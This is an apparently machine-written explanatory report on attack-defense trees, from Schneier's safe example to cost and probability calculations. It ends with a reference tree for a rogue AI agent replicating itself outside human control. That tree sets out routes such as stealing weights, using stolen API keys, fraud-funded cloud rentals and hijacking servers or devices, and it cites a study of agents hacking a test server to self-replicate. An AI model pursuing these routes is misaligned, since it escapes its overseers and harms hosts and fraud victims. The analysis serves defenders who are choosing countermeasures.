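# Attack-defense trees and countermeasures against self-replicating AI

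## What is an attack-defense tree?

An attack-defense tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker can reach a goal. The defender's countermeasures branch off the steps they block, and the attacker's responses branch off the countermeasures. Security engineers have used these trees and closely related diagrams to study systems such as electronic voting and industrial control systems.

The attacker can be a human or a rogue agent, which is an AI system that acts on its own, outside the control of its developer or any operator. Anyone who has an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on suitable hardware. A rogue agent that had its own weights and a suitable machine could therefore start another working copy of itself. This is called replication. Once several copies are running, switching one off leaves the others running.

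Several parties could stop the agent: the company that rents out machines, the firms that process payments, the host that can shut it down, and the laboratory that guards the weights. But a countermeasure can work perfectly where it is applied and still change nothing, because the agent takes another route. The reason for drawing a map of routes is that it makes this problem much harder to miss than a list of countermeasures does.

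### Attack trees

The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularized the method in *Attack Trees* (1999) with the example of a safe. The root, at the top of the tree, is the thief's goal of opening the safe. Below it are four ways to do so: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily. Some of these split further. For example, a thief can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner. The 'leaves' of the tree are the single steps that need no more splitting.

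A smaller example is a house whose doors have no locks yet. A burglar can walk in through the front or back door, or use a ladder to climb in through an upstairs window.

- Get into the house (root, an OR node)
  - Enter by a door (OR node)
    - Walk in at the front door (leaf)
    - Walk in at the back door (leaf)
  - Enter by the upstairs window (AND node)
    - Bring a ladder (leaf)
    - Open the window (leaf)

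An OR node is achieved if any one of the sub-goals below it is achieved, while an AND node requires all of them. To get in through a window four metres up, for example, the burglar needs both a ladder and an open window. Schneier's basic test is to mark every leaf possible or impossible and work upwards. An OR node is possible if any child is, and an AND node only if every child is. In his safe example, two attacks are possible under this test, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination. In the house example, the window branch is impossible without the ladder, but the root stays possible because the burglar can still use the doors.

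Drawing the tree is useful mostly because it shows where effort is wasted. Schneier's larger example is PGP, an e-mail encryption program whose users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. On the tree, breaking the key is one branch among many, and far from the easiest. An attacker can instead record the victim's keystrokes or plant a program on the victim's computer, and a longer key prevents neither.

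A tree's weakness is that it contains only the attacks somebody thought of. Schneier advises giving the draft to another person, letting them add what they can, and repeating the process, possibly for months. He concedes that a forgotten attack always remains possible. That risk is tolerable for burglary, which is old and well documented. Nobody has a comparable record for rogue AI agents, so analysts should be less confident in any tree of their options.

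Schneier also used the tree to test defenses, by playing what he called "what if" games. In one version of the safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person better, so that the bribe now costs $80,000. The cheapest attack is then to hire thugs to make threats, which costs $60,000. The raise has made the safe more expensive to attack, but by less than the increase in the bribe. The diagram doesn't show the raise, only the new number on a leaf, so a reader who comes to the tree later cannot tell which defenses it already assumes or how a thief might get round them.

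### Adding the defender

*Attack–defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2014) adds the defender to the attack tree; a first version of the work appeared in 2010. Every node belongs to one of two players, the attacker or the defender, and nodes are linked in two ways. A refinement splits a goal into sub-goals of the same player, by AND or by OR, as in an attack tree. A countermeasure link joins a node to one child that belongs to the other player. Any node can have such a child, including the root and the leaves.

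A countermeasure is itself a node, so it can split into parts and have its own countermeasure, a counter-attack, which the defender can counter again. Each node can have only one countermeasure, but this doesn't restrict what the tree can represent, because a defender with two independent measures against the same step can group them under a single OR node.

The worked example is a data centre, where passwords show how attacks and defences alternate. Users choose names and dictionary words, so attackers try the words in a dictionary. The centre then requires strong passwords. People cannot remember those, so they write them on sticky notes or reuse one password for several accounts, and an attacker can now look for the note or break into a weaker system where the same password works. Similarly, the centre hires a guard to watch the building, but the guard needs keys to every room, which gives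 attackers a reason to bribe, overpower or rob the guard. The centre counters all three attacks with video cameras.

The house example works the same way. The owner puts a lock on the front door. The burglar could get around it by finding the spare key under the mat, so the owner leaves the spare key with a neighbour.

- Get into the house (attack, OR)
  - Enter by a door (attack, OR)
    - Walk in at the front door (attack)
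      - *countermeasure:* lock the front door (defense)
        - *counter-attack:* find the spare key (attack)
          - *countermeasure:* leave the spare key with a neighbour (defense)
    - Walk in at the back door (attack)
  - Enter by the upstairs window (attack, AND)
    - Bring a ladder (attack)
    - Open the window (attack)

A player wins at a node with a countermeasure if it achieves its own goal there and the other player fails to achieve the countermeasure (goal AND NOT countermeasure). The countermeasure is itself a node, so the same rule applies to it, and so on down the chain.

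Now give each leaf a letter that is true if the player carries out that step. F and B stand for the front and back doors, L for the ladder, W for the window, K for the lock, S for finding the spare key and N for leaving it with the neighbour. The burglar gets in exactly when this formula is true:

[F AND NOT (K AND NOT (S AND NOT N))] OR B OR (L AND W)

The long bracket is easiest to read from the inside out. If the key is with the neighbour, the search under the mat fails and the lock keeps the burglar from entering through the front door. If the key is under the mat and the burglar finds it, the lock no longer prevents this. Neither case affects B, so a burglar who tries the back door gets in either way.

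Without the neighbour, the front-door part shrinks to F AND NOT (K AND NOT S). Kordy and colleagues list an equation that lets us rewrite this as (F AND NOT K) OR (F AND S), which means the burglar enters by the front door if nobody has locked it, or with the key. A lock that can be beaten therefore adds a second step to the route but doesn't remove it. The lock may still be worth having if that step is slow, expensive or likely to attract attention.

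A defense can also split into parts, and an AND for the defender is then an OR for the attacker, and vice versa. Suppose the owner protects the window with an alarm, which helps only if it rings AND somebody comes. The burglar needs only one of these to fail, so it is enough to cut the wire or pick a house where no neighbour will hear the alarm. If the owner instead relies on a window catch OR a guard dog, either of which is enough to stop the burglar, the burglar has to defeat both.

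An attack-defense tree is formally equivalent to a game between two players in which one wins and the other loses. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) proved in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* that either can be converted into the other without changing the outcome. Adding a defender also doesn't make the yes-or-no analysis harder to compute, since algorithms written for plain attack trees can process attack-defense trees too.

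Attack-defense trees, however, leave out timing and order. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of the field, classes them as static methods for this reason. The same node represents police who arrive in three minutes and police who arrive in thirty. If a defense depends on acting faster than the attacker, an analyst has to get the speeds from another source.

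### Where the lock hangs

Leave the spare key aside and consider one lock, K, in three positions on the tree.

| Position of the lock | The burglar gets in when | Ways in once the lock is on |
|---|---|---|
| On the leaf "walk in at the front door" | (F AND NOT K) OR B OR (L AND W) | Back door; ladder and window |
| On the OR node "enter by a door" | ((F OR B) AND NOT K) OR (L AND W) | Ladder and window |
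| On the root | (F OR B OR (L AND W)) AND NOT K | None |

The letters are the same throughout and so is the lock. Only its position differs, and the house goes from nearly open to sealed.

Kordy and colleagues give equations for each of these moves. Putting a countermeasure on an OR node is equivalent to putting it on every child, which is why the lock in the middle row shuts both doors. A countermeasure on only one child of an OR node is much weaker. Their equation treats it as a countermeasure on the whole node that the remaining children counter-attack. In the house, locking only the front door is equivalent to locking both doors but letting the burglar undo the lock by using the back door. Reaching the same goal through a leaf that the countermeasure does not cover is a bypass, and it logically defeats the countermeasure just as breaking the lock would.

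At an AND node, by contrast, the attacker needs every child, so a countermeasure on one child protects the whole node. If a burglar needs both a ladder and an open upstairs window, a good catch on the window is enough to stop him. A defender with a small budget should therefore look for AND nodes first and be wary of any measure that covers only one branch of an OR node. In a large tree, the defender has to calculate a cut, which is a set of leaves that closes every route to the goal if all of them are blocked.

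A countermeasure's position in the tree is a claim about the world. The notation allows the front-door lock to be drawn at the root, but that claim would be false because the lock does not stop a person on a ladder. A countermeasure belongs at the root only if every route has to pass it, like a locked gate in a wall too high for any ladder. It is easy to attach a countermeasure one level too high. For example, an identity check at a cloud provider may block an agent from renting a machine there, but attaching the check to the broader goal "get a machine" would also assume that the agent has no other way to get one.

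The yes-or-no formula also leaves out quantity. It treats K in the middle row as one thing that is either on or off, whereas a real owner needs two locks for two doors. Kordy and colleagues make the same point about the doors of their data centre, and offer an alternative, the multiset reading, which counts repeated steps. The choice of reading also affects the attacker's steps. As *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) explains, the multiset reading counts a step that serves two branches as performed twice, once for each branch. This is correct for a bribe, which the burglar must pay each time, but not for a ladder, which the burglar can carry to the next window. With a rogue agent, the analyst has to decide whether each resource can be reused, like a stolen file, or is used up, like money.

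The formula is also crude because it assumes that a step always works once someone takes it. Kordy and colleagues themselves point out that trying every word in a dictionary does not guarantee finding the password. They allow a version in which each node is effective, partly effective or ineffective. An AND node takes the lowest value among its children and an OR node takes the highest, while NOT swaps effective and ineffective and leaves partly effective unchanged. If the front door is the only way in and its lock is partly effective, the burglar's attack is also partly effective, so the tree should not show that route as closed.

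### Earlier and rival forms

Schneier built on earlier work. Reliability engineers had drawn fault trees, which trace how a machine can fail, since the 1960s. According to the survey by Kordy and colleagues, Weiss applied the idea to security in 1991 under the name of threat logic trees, and Salter and others first used the term "attack trees" in 1998. Researchers later added defenses in several ways. In 2006, Bistarelli and others proposed defense trees, in which each leaf of an attack tree carries a set of countermeasures. They used them to compare the defender's return on a security investment with the attacker's return on an attack. A defense tree can show the lock and the window catch, but because it attaches countermeasures only to leaves, the analyst must repeat the wall round the whole property at each leaf and cannot include the spare key. In the same year, Edge and others derived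 a separate "protection tree" of defenses from an existing attack tree.

The closest alternative is the attack countermeasure tree. *Attack countermeasure trees (ACT)* (Roy, Kim and Trivedi, 2012) applies it to attacks on internet routing and an industrial control system, and to a malicious insider. As in an attack-defense tree, countermeasures may sit at any level, but they come in two types, detection and mitigation. A camera that films a burglar provides detection, but stopping the theft also takes mitigation, such as a guard who throws the burglar out. An attack-defense tree has only one type of defense node, though the analyst can get much the same effect by placing "notice the burglar" and "remove the burglar" under a defender's AND node. The distinction matters for rogue agents because the organisation that notices one may have no power to switch it off.

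According to the survey, the attack countermeasure tree has no way to refine or counter a defense. The attack-defense tree is better suited to modelling an opponent that can look at an obstacle and try something else, because showing the counter-attack then matters more than having a separate symbol for detection. The survey found more than 30 other forms in 2013, and *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) compared 70.

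## How do you calculate whether a countermeasure closes every route?

For a small tree, an analyst can list by hand every way of reaching the goal and check whether the countermeasure blocks at least one step in each. If some ways stay open, the analyst can use numbers on the leaves to calculate how much the countermeasure still achieves, which is often less than one would guess.

### Minimal attacks and cuts

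A minimal attack is a set of leaves that reaches the goal but would fail if any one leaf were removed. The unlocked house has three: walking in at the front door, {F}; walking in at the back door, {B}; and using the ladder and the window, {L, W}. A burglar who carries a ladder through the front door also gets in, but {F, L} isn't minimal because he doesn't need the ladder.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, read the minimal attacks off the tree's logical formula. The analyst multiplies out the brackets, as in school algebra, until the formula is a list of AND groups joined by OR, and then deletes any group that contains the whole of another group. The house formula, F OR B OR (L AND W), already has this form. Now suppose the burglar is after the piano and needs a van, V, however he gets in. The formula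 becomes

V AND (F OR B OR (L AND W))

and multiplies out to (V AND F) OR (V AND B) OR (V AND L AND W). The minimal attacks are now {V, F}, {V, B} and {V, L, W}.

On a larger tree, working upwards from the leaves is easier. A leaf's only minimal attack is the leaf itself. At an OR node, the analyst pools the children's lists of minimal attacks. At an AND node, the analyst merges one attack from each child's list, in every possible combination, so the list can get long. A goal with ten stages and two options at each stage has 1,024 minimal attacks.

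The same formula yields the cuts, the sets of leaves that close every route if the defender blocks them all. Put NOT in front of it to get the conditions under which the attacker fails. NOT turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND, so for the house without the van the result is

(NOT F) AND (NOT B) AND ((NOT L) OR (NOT W))

The smallest cuts are therefore {F, B, L} and {F, B, W}: both doors, plus either the ladder or the window. With the van in the tree, the formula starts with (NOT V) OR, and {V} is a cut by itself. (Reliability engineers use "cut set" for nearly the opposite, a set of faults that brings the system down. The "mincuts" of Roy (2010), in *Attack Countermeasure Trees*, follow that usage and are attacks.)

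Minimal attacks give an exact test for any countermeasure. Let D be the set of leaves it blocks. The countermeasure closes the goal if D contains at least one leaf from every minimal attack, and only then. The proof takes two steps:

- Suppose D misses some minimal attack. The attacker can still carry out every step of that attack, and so reaches the goal.
- Suppose D touches every minimal attack. Take any set of steps that would reach the goal, and strip out unnecessary steps until none is left. What remains is a minimal attack, so it contains a leaf in D. The attacker cannot carry out that step, and the original set fails.

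A countermeasure that blocks only one leaf closes every route to the goal only if that leaf appears in every minimal attack, as V does. A lock on the front door blocks only F, so the attack {V, B} remains open.

Under this test, blocking one child closes an AND node, because every minimal attack on the node includes an attack on each child. An OR node closes only when every child is blocked, because its list of minimal attacks combines the children's lists, and blocking one child leaves the other children's attacks intact.

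This also means that the number of attacks is a poor guide to how hard a goal is to close. The ten-stage goal has 1,024 minimal attacks, but a defender can stop them all with two blocks by blocking both options at any one stage. If the attacker instead has ten alternatives with two steps each, there are only ten minimal attacks, but the defender needs ten blocks to stop them.

The test assumes that a blocked leaf stays blocked. If the spare key, S, opens the front-door lock, the attack {V, F} is still possible as {V, F, S}. To find out whether a countermeasure closes every route to the goal, an analyst first has to add the counter-attacks to the minimal attacks.

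### Probability

Most countermeasures make a step less likely to work without ruling it out. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) uses a general method to calculate the effect on the whole tree. You assign a value to each leaf, then combine the values upwards to the root, using one operation at OR nodes and another at AND nodes.

If the steps are independent, the attacker's chance of success at an AND node is the product of the children's probabilities of success. At an OR node, the attacker fails only if every child fails, so the chance of success is 1 minus the product of the children's probabilities of failure. A countermeasure that works with probability q multiplies the attack's chance of success by 1 − q.

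The example is an attack on a server in which every action, including the firewall, has a 0.4 chance of working. An insider needs both a connection and a colleague's login details, so that route has a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Stealing the server has a chance of 0.4. An outsider succeeds only if the attack works and the firewall fails, so that route has a chance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The attacker's chance of succeeding by at least one route is 0.62. It would be 0.70 without the firewall, and a perfect firewall would lower it only to 0.50 because the other two routes would still be open.

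The attacker's chance of success rises with the number of alternatives. Suppose an attacker has four independent alternatives, each with a 0.3 chance of working. The chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so the attacker succeeds with probability of about 0.76.

| What the defender does | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 |
| Halves the chance of one alternative | 0.71 |
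| Blocks one alternative completely | 0.66 |
| Halves the chance of all four | 0.48 |
| Blocks three alternatives completely | 0.30 |
| Halves a step that all four need | 0.38 |

In the last row, all four alternatives also need a shared step, such as the van, which worked every time before the defender interfered. The chance of that step multiplies the chance of everything else, so halving it halves the total, whatever the other numbers are. This lowers the total more than completely blocking two of the four alternatives, which would leave the attacker at 0.51.

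Being able to repeat a step helps an attacker in much the same way as having several alternatives. Four independent tries at a step with a 0.3 chance of success give a 0.76 chance that at least one succeeds, the same as four independent alternatives at 0.3 each. Software can often retry easily, so an analyst should ask whether a leaf's probability refers to one attempt or to all the attempts the attacker has time for.

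Independence is a strong assumption, and Kordy and colleagues restrict the calculation to trees without dependent actions. If the four alternatives succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on whether anyone is watching, the attacker's chance is 0.3 instead of 0.76. Blocking one of them then leaves the chance at 0.3, because the other three succeed whenever the blocked one would have.

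Many attack-tree tools calculate the probability of the most likely single attack by taking the largest value at each OR node. If four alternatives each have a 0.3 probability of success, the result is 0.3, and it remains 0.3 after the defender blocks three of them. That figure is right for an attacker who gets only one attempt, but if the attacker can try every alternative, the analyst needs the probability that at least one succeeds.

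In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) estimate the leaf values from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of some 600 techniques that attackers have used in real campaigns. For each technique, they calculate how often attackers used it for a given purpose, relative to all the techniques used for that purpose. They caution that the catalogue covers only attacks that became public and doesn't record how often a technique works when tried. A technique that appears in 77% of campaigns is probably a likelier threat than one that appears in 2%, but it isn't necessarily more likely to succeed.

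With data this weak, an analyst should trust a total such as 0.76 less than results that hold for any numbers, like the halving in the last row of the table.

### Cost

The recipe for finding the cheapest attack is to add the costs at each AND node and take the smallest cost at each OR node. In the server example, the insider needs both a connection (€100) and login details (€200), for a total of €300. Stealing the server costs €400, so the insider's attack is the cheapest. Kordy and colleagues treat the firewall as fully effective here, so they remove the outsider's branch before calculating. Giving that branch an infinite cost has the same effect.

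Suppose three routes cost the attacker 10, 12 and 40. Making the first unaffordable raises the attacker's minimum cost by only 2, to 12, even if the defender spent a great deal to do it. Blocking the second route as well raises it to 40. In general, a countermeasure on the cheapest route alone can't raise the attacker's minimum cost by more than the gap between that route and the next cheapest. Schneier's safe owner met this limit when paying an employee more made threats the cheapest option.

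A gap of 2 can still be decisive, depending on the attacker's budget. An attacker with a budget of 11 can afford the first route but not the second, so the countermeasure blocks the goal. An attacker with a budget of 12 can afford the second route, so the countermeasure doesn't prevent the attack. A leaf's cost is therefore of little use without an estimate of the attacker's budget.

If the defender adds 10 to the cost of a step that every route needs, all three routes cost 10 more, and so does the cheapest attack.

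Kordy and colleagues point out that "What does the attack cost?" is not yet a question that a tree can answer. The analyst has to say whose costs are meant, whether to look for the lowest or the average, and whether the attacker can reuse tools. Each choice can change an operation. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues list the usual ones:

| Question about the attacker | At an OR node | At an AND node |
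|---|---|---|
| Cheapest attack | Smallest | Sum |
| Fastest attack, one step at a time | Smallest | Sum |
| Fastest attack, all steps at once | Smallest | Largest |
| Least skill needed | Smallest | Largest |
| Likeliest single attack | Largest | Product |

As Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues explain, Mauw and Oostdijk had already shown that one pass from the leaves to the root gives the right answer in cases like these. The method works when the AND operation distributes over the OR operation, as addition does over taking the minimum: 3 + min(10, 12) = min(3 + 10, 3 + 12). The pass visits each node once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The total chance of success doesn't fit this pattern, because it depends on all successful attacks and not just the minimal ones, but a single pass can also compute it if the steps are independent.

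The defender can use the same pass to find the cheapest cut by swapping the operations, adding costs at OR nodes and taking the smallest cost at AND nodes. Suppose a lock costs €100 per door, a window catch €50 and a ladder chain €20. The cheapest way to close the house without the van costs 100 + 100 + min(50, 20) = €220.

All of this holds for a true tree, in which each leaf has only one parent.

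### Steps that several routes share

Suppose there are two routes to a goal. One needs steps a and m, and the other needs steps b and m, so the formula is (a AND m) OR (b AND m). Each step works half the time.

The attacker needs m, which works half the time, and at least one of a and b, which works three-quarters of the time, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Working upwards through the tree gives 0.4375, which is too high. That method gives each route a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, then calculates the chance that both fail as 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which treats the routes as independent even though both need m.

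The first calculation is wrong because it treats m as two independent events, one for each route. It includes cases in which m fails for the first route and works for the second, which cannot happen when m is a single event. The three steps have eight equally likely combinations of outcomes, and the attacker wins in three of them. With two separate copies of m, there are sixteen combinations, and the attacker wins in seven.

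The upward pass can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker needs (a OR b) AND (b OR c), again with every step at 0.5, the pass gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The true chance is 0.625, because b alone meets both conditions. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use this second structure to show the same error with money. Suppose a costs 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4. The upward pass counts b twice, for a total of 4, but an attacker only has to pay for b once, so an analyst would think the system twice as expensive to attack as it is.

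Drawing a shared step as two separate leaves can make a defender miss the best countermeasure, which is worse than a numerical error when looking for a cut. The minimal attacks in the first example are {a, m} and {b, m}, so blocking m closes the goal. If the tree shows m as two unrelated leaves, m1 and m2, the minimal attacks appear to be {a, m1} and {b, m2}, and no single block appears to be enough.

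You can also make the opposite mistake and treat two different events as one because they have the same label. "Pay for a machine" is one leaf if a single payment processor handles every purchase, but several leaves if the attacker can switch between processors.

Counting a shared step twice doesn't affect some calculations. Using a ladder twice takes no more skill than using it once, so calculating the least skill an attack requires gives the right answer even when routes share steps. So does calculating the time of the fastest attack if all steps run at once. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove this for operations where repeating a value changes nothing and adding steps never improves an attack.

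The other questions are hard in general when a step can have several parents. The same paper proves that finding the smallest successful attack in such trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all of them. The proof shows that a fast method would also give a fast way to solve a standard hard problem in logic, deciding whether a formula can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables.

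Their algorithm uses a binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart that checks each leaf at most once on any path. For the example with a, b and m, it could start with m. If m fails, the attack fails. If m works, the flowchart checks a. If a works, the attack succeeds, and if a fails, the attack succeeds only if b works. The probability of success is therefore 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375, which is the true value because the calculation counts m only once.

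The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the flowchart, which in the worst case doubles with each added leaf. In practice the flowcharts are usually compact, but their size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-hard. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues reduce the work further by separately solving any part of the tree that shares no steps with the rest.

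None of this is a problem for a small tree, because nine leaves have only 512 combinations of "works" and "fails", and a computer can check them all in an instant.

### Which step matters most?

With probabilities on the leaves, an analyst can rank the steps. Reliability engineers use a measure called Birnbaum importance, and analysts have carried it over to attack countermeasure trees. For a step A it is

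P(goal, if A succeeds) − P(goal, if A fails)

In the example of four alternatives at 0.3, the attacker is certain to reach the goal if one alternative succeeds. If that alternative fails, the other three still give the attacker a 0.657 chance, so the importance of each alternative is 1 − 0.657, or 0.343. If all four need the same step, the attacker's chance is 0.76 when that step succeeds and 0 when it fails, so the step's importance is 0.76. Multiplying an alternative's importance by the reduction in its probability gives the reduction in the total. Lowering one alternative from 0.3 to 0.15 therefore lowers the total by 0.15 × 0.343, or about 0.05, which is the drop from 0.76 to 0.71 in the table above.

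*Decision Networks for Modeling and Analysis of Attack/Defense Scenarios in Critical Infrastructures* (Codetta-Raiteri, Portinale and Terruggia, 2014) does this calculation for Roy and colleagues' internet-routing tree. The attacker wants to keep breaking the connection that two routers use to exchange routing information, either by sending forged messages or by taking over a router. Each of the three countermeasures combines detection with mitigation. One of them detects with probability 0.8 and mitigates with probability 0.5, so it works in 40% of cases.

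Taking over the router came out as the most important step, because most of the danger lies on that branch. With no countermeasures, the expected loss is 106,554 on an assumed damage of 250,000, which corresponds to a success probability of 0.426. Filtering and authenticating messages lowers this only to 0.418, since it counters forgery and does not protect the router branch. All three countermeasures together lower it to 0.274.

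The three countermeasures cost 120 units in total and reduce the expected loss by about 38,000, or about 317 for each unit spent. That is an excellent return, but the attack still succeeds more than a quarter of the time, so a high return on investment doesn't mean that every route is closed.

Birnbaum importance can be high for a step that achieves the goal by itself when nobody stops it, like the router step, or for one that every route needs, like the van. Blocking the step closes every route only in the second case. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to look at the second term of the formula, which is the probability of reaching the goal when step A fails. If that probability is zero, A is a cut. If not, some route bypasses A, however high its score.

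### Counter-attacks and budgets

When the attacker can answer a countermeasure, the defender needs a list of defenses for each possible attack, including any counter-attacks. *How well can I secure my system?* (Kordy and Wideł, 2017) extracts that list from the tree. It first finds every set of steps that a sensible attacker might use against some combination of defenses. For each set, it then finds the smallest groups of countermeasures that defeat it.

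In one example, Eve wants the password to Bob's computer. She can guess it, or she can take the file of scrambled passwords and unscramble it with a cracking program. Bob can choose a password too strong for the program, or encrypt his disk with either a second password or a key file. Eve can then steal the disk that holds the key file or, if Bob has had no security training, watch him type the second password. The tree yields five attacks and ten pairings of an attack with a defense that stops it.

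Bob can then choose which measures to buy by solving an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables here are all yes or no. They represent whether he takes each measure, whether each group of measures is complete, and whether each attack is still open. Within a budget, he can minimize the number of open attacks, minimize the worst damage among them, or maximize the cost of the cheapest open attack.

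Bob has 50 minutes for countermeasures. Learning to choose a strong enough password takes 60 minutes, encryption with a password 20, encryption with a key file 30, and the training 25. The program picks password encryption and the training, which together take 45 minutes and stop all four attacks that involve the file. If the training took 45 minutes, the best choice would be both kinds of encryption, which would stop three of the four attacks.

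But Eve can still use a fifth attack, guessing, which no countermeasure in the tree prevents. By the test for minimal attacks, nothing Bob can buy closes every route to the goal, so Eve may get in even if he stops the other four attacks. Minimizing the number of open attacks is a reasonable aim only if the attacker doesn't know which ones are open. Against an attacker who looks for the gap, raising the cost of the cheapest remaining attack is a better aim.

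Several steps of the method take exponential time in the worst case, and in tests on random trees, a tree's shape affected the running time more than its size did. A tree with 500 nodes took less than a second. One with 28 nodes took more than 21 minutes, mostly in the solver, because the tree had 8,191 attacks. For one tree with 80 nodes, listing the attacks took over three hours, although there were only three attacks. Kordy and Wideł attribute the slow listing to defense nodes with many alternatives. They also assume that no step appears twice in the tree and that every action succeeds, so the method has neither the strengths nor the problems of the probability calculation.

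*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) computes the whole trade-off curve between the defender's spending and the attacker's, rather than the result for one fixed budget. For each amount the defender might spend, the curve gives the most they can force an attacker to spend, assuming the attacker sees the defenses and then picks the cheapest attack left.

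The paper's smallest example has two alternative attacks, which cost 5 and 10. Blocking the first costs the defender 4 and blocking the second costs 8.

| Defender blocks | Defender spends | Cheapest attack left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| First attack | 4 | 10 |
| Second attack | 8 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | None |

The third row is left off the curve because it costs the defender 8 without raising the attacker's cost. The curve has three points, and only the last closes every route to the goal.

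The curve can have as many points as there are combinations of defenses, so the worst case is again exponential. But on trees of 300 to 325 nodes without shared steps, the upward pass took about a thousandth of a second. The method for shared steps uses decision diagrams that put all the defender's choices before the attacker's. It took about a thousand seconds at that size. Checking every combination could take nearly three hours on trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

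Copae and colleagues also show how a shared step changes such a curve. In their case study, a thief can take money from a bank account by using a stolen card at a cash machine or by logging in to online banking. One phishing message can get both the username and the password. When they treated this as two separate phishing attacks so that the upward pass would work, the cheapest attack on an undefended account cost 90, and a defender could raise that to 150 by spending 30. When phishing is a single shared step, the cheapest attack costs 80, and spending 30 raises that only to 90. The costs are in invented units, but the error changes the advice, because the first measure to buy costs 30 on the faulty tree and 20 on the correct one.

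## What does the tree for AI replication look like?

The reference tree was made for this report and does not come from a published study. It is meant for testing countermeasures, so it includes only steps that a cloud company, payment firm, host or laboratory might try to block.

The root represents a copy of the agent running on a machine with no developer or operator in charge of the copy. The machine may well have an owner, but the owner doesn't direct the agent and may not know it is there. A copy needs both a model and hardware to run on, so the root is an AND node.

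- A copy of the agent runs outside anyone's control (root, AND)
  - MODEL (OR)
    - w1: steal the weights of a closed model
    - w2: use an open-weight model
    - w3: use a hosted model through someone else's account or key
  - MACHINES (OR)
    - Rent a machine (AND)
      - Provider (OR)
        - r: a provider that checks identity
        - u: a provider that does not
      - Money (OR)
        - f: fraud or theft
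        - e: earned or donated money
    - h: take over servers or another party's cloud account
    - d: take over consumer devices

### The nine leaves

A company keeps the weights of a closed model to itself, so an agent built on one can't simply copy its own weights. It has to steal them (w1) or do without them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents based on Claude and GPT models to break into a test server and set up a working AI system there. These agents had no way to transfer their own weights, so they installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead (w2).

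It is debatable whether the result is a copy, because the new agent can have the old one's instructions but runs on a different and probably weaker model. The reference tree includes this case because somebody still has to find the new agent and switch it off.

Open weights are also easy to get. In some of the successful runs, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, without anyone suggesting it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, notes in its assessment of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

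With w3 there are no weights to copy. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant studied in *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), can run on a user's computer while a hosted model such as Claude does the reasoning. Copying such an agent only requires copying the program, its memory and the key to the account. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* describes this kind of replication and predicts that early examples will use leading commercial models and later ones will run open models of their own, which would be a move from w3 to w2. Stolen keys already circulate among human attackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used them to attack several victims.

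On the other side of the tree, renting requires both a provider and money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that an agent would struggle to use ordinary banks because it has no legal identity, and so would depend on services that accept cryptocurrency. In that scenario the agent earns money, keeps it in a digital wallet it controls and pays for its own computing, so it uses e and most likely u. An agent with a stolen payment card would use f instead.

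The last two leaves, h and d, require neither a provider nor money. They are separate because the machines differ so much. A server in a data centre can run a large model and usually has a professional administrator. A television box can do very little by itself, and its owner probably never checks what it is running.

Each leaf stands for a whole category, so "block u" means blocking every provider that doesn't check identity, and "block h" means securing every server the agent could break into.

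### Eighteen attacks and three cuts

As a formula, the agent reaches the root when this is true:

(w1 OR w2 OR w3) AND (((r OR u) AND (f OR e)) OR h OR d)

The tree has three ways to get a model and six ways to get a machine. Four of the six are ways to rent, one for each combination of two kinds of provider and two kinds of money, and the other two are hijacking servers and hijacking devices. Any way to get a model can be combined with any way to get a machine, which gives 3 × 6 = 18 minimal attacks.

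| How the agent gets a machine | Stolen weights | Open weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents with an identity check, by fraud | {w1, r, f} | {w2, r, f} | {w3, r, f} |
| Rents with an identity check, with earned money | {w1, r, e} | {w2, r, e} | {w3, r, e} |
| Rents without a check, by fraud | {w1, u, f} | {w2, u, f} | {w3, u, f} |
| Rents without a check, with earned money | {w1, u, e} | {w2, u, e} | {w3, u, e} |
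| Takes over servers or a cloud account | {w1, h} | {w2, h} | {w3, h} |
| Takes over consumer devices | {w1, d} | {w2, d} | {w3, d} |

None of the nine leaves appears in more than six of the 18, so no single leaf is a cut.

The agent fails if it can get no model, or if it can get no machine. Leaving it without a model takes all three of w1, w2 and w3. Leaving it without a machine takes h, d and the whole renting branch, and renting is an AND node, so the defender can close it from either side, by blocking both kinds of provider or both kinds of money. That makes three cuts:

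- {w1, w2, w3}: the agent can't get a model.
- {r, u, h, d}: nobody rents it a machine, and it can't hijack one.
- {f, e, h, d}: it has no money to rent with, and it can't hijack a machine.

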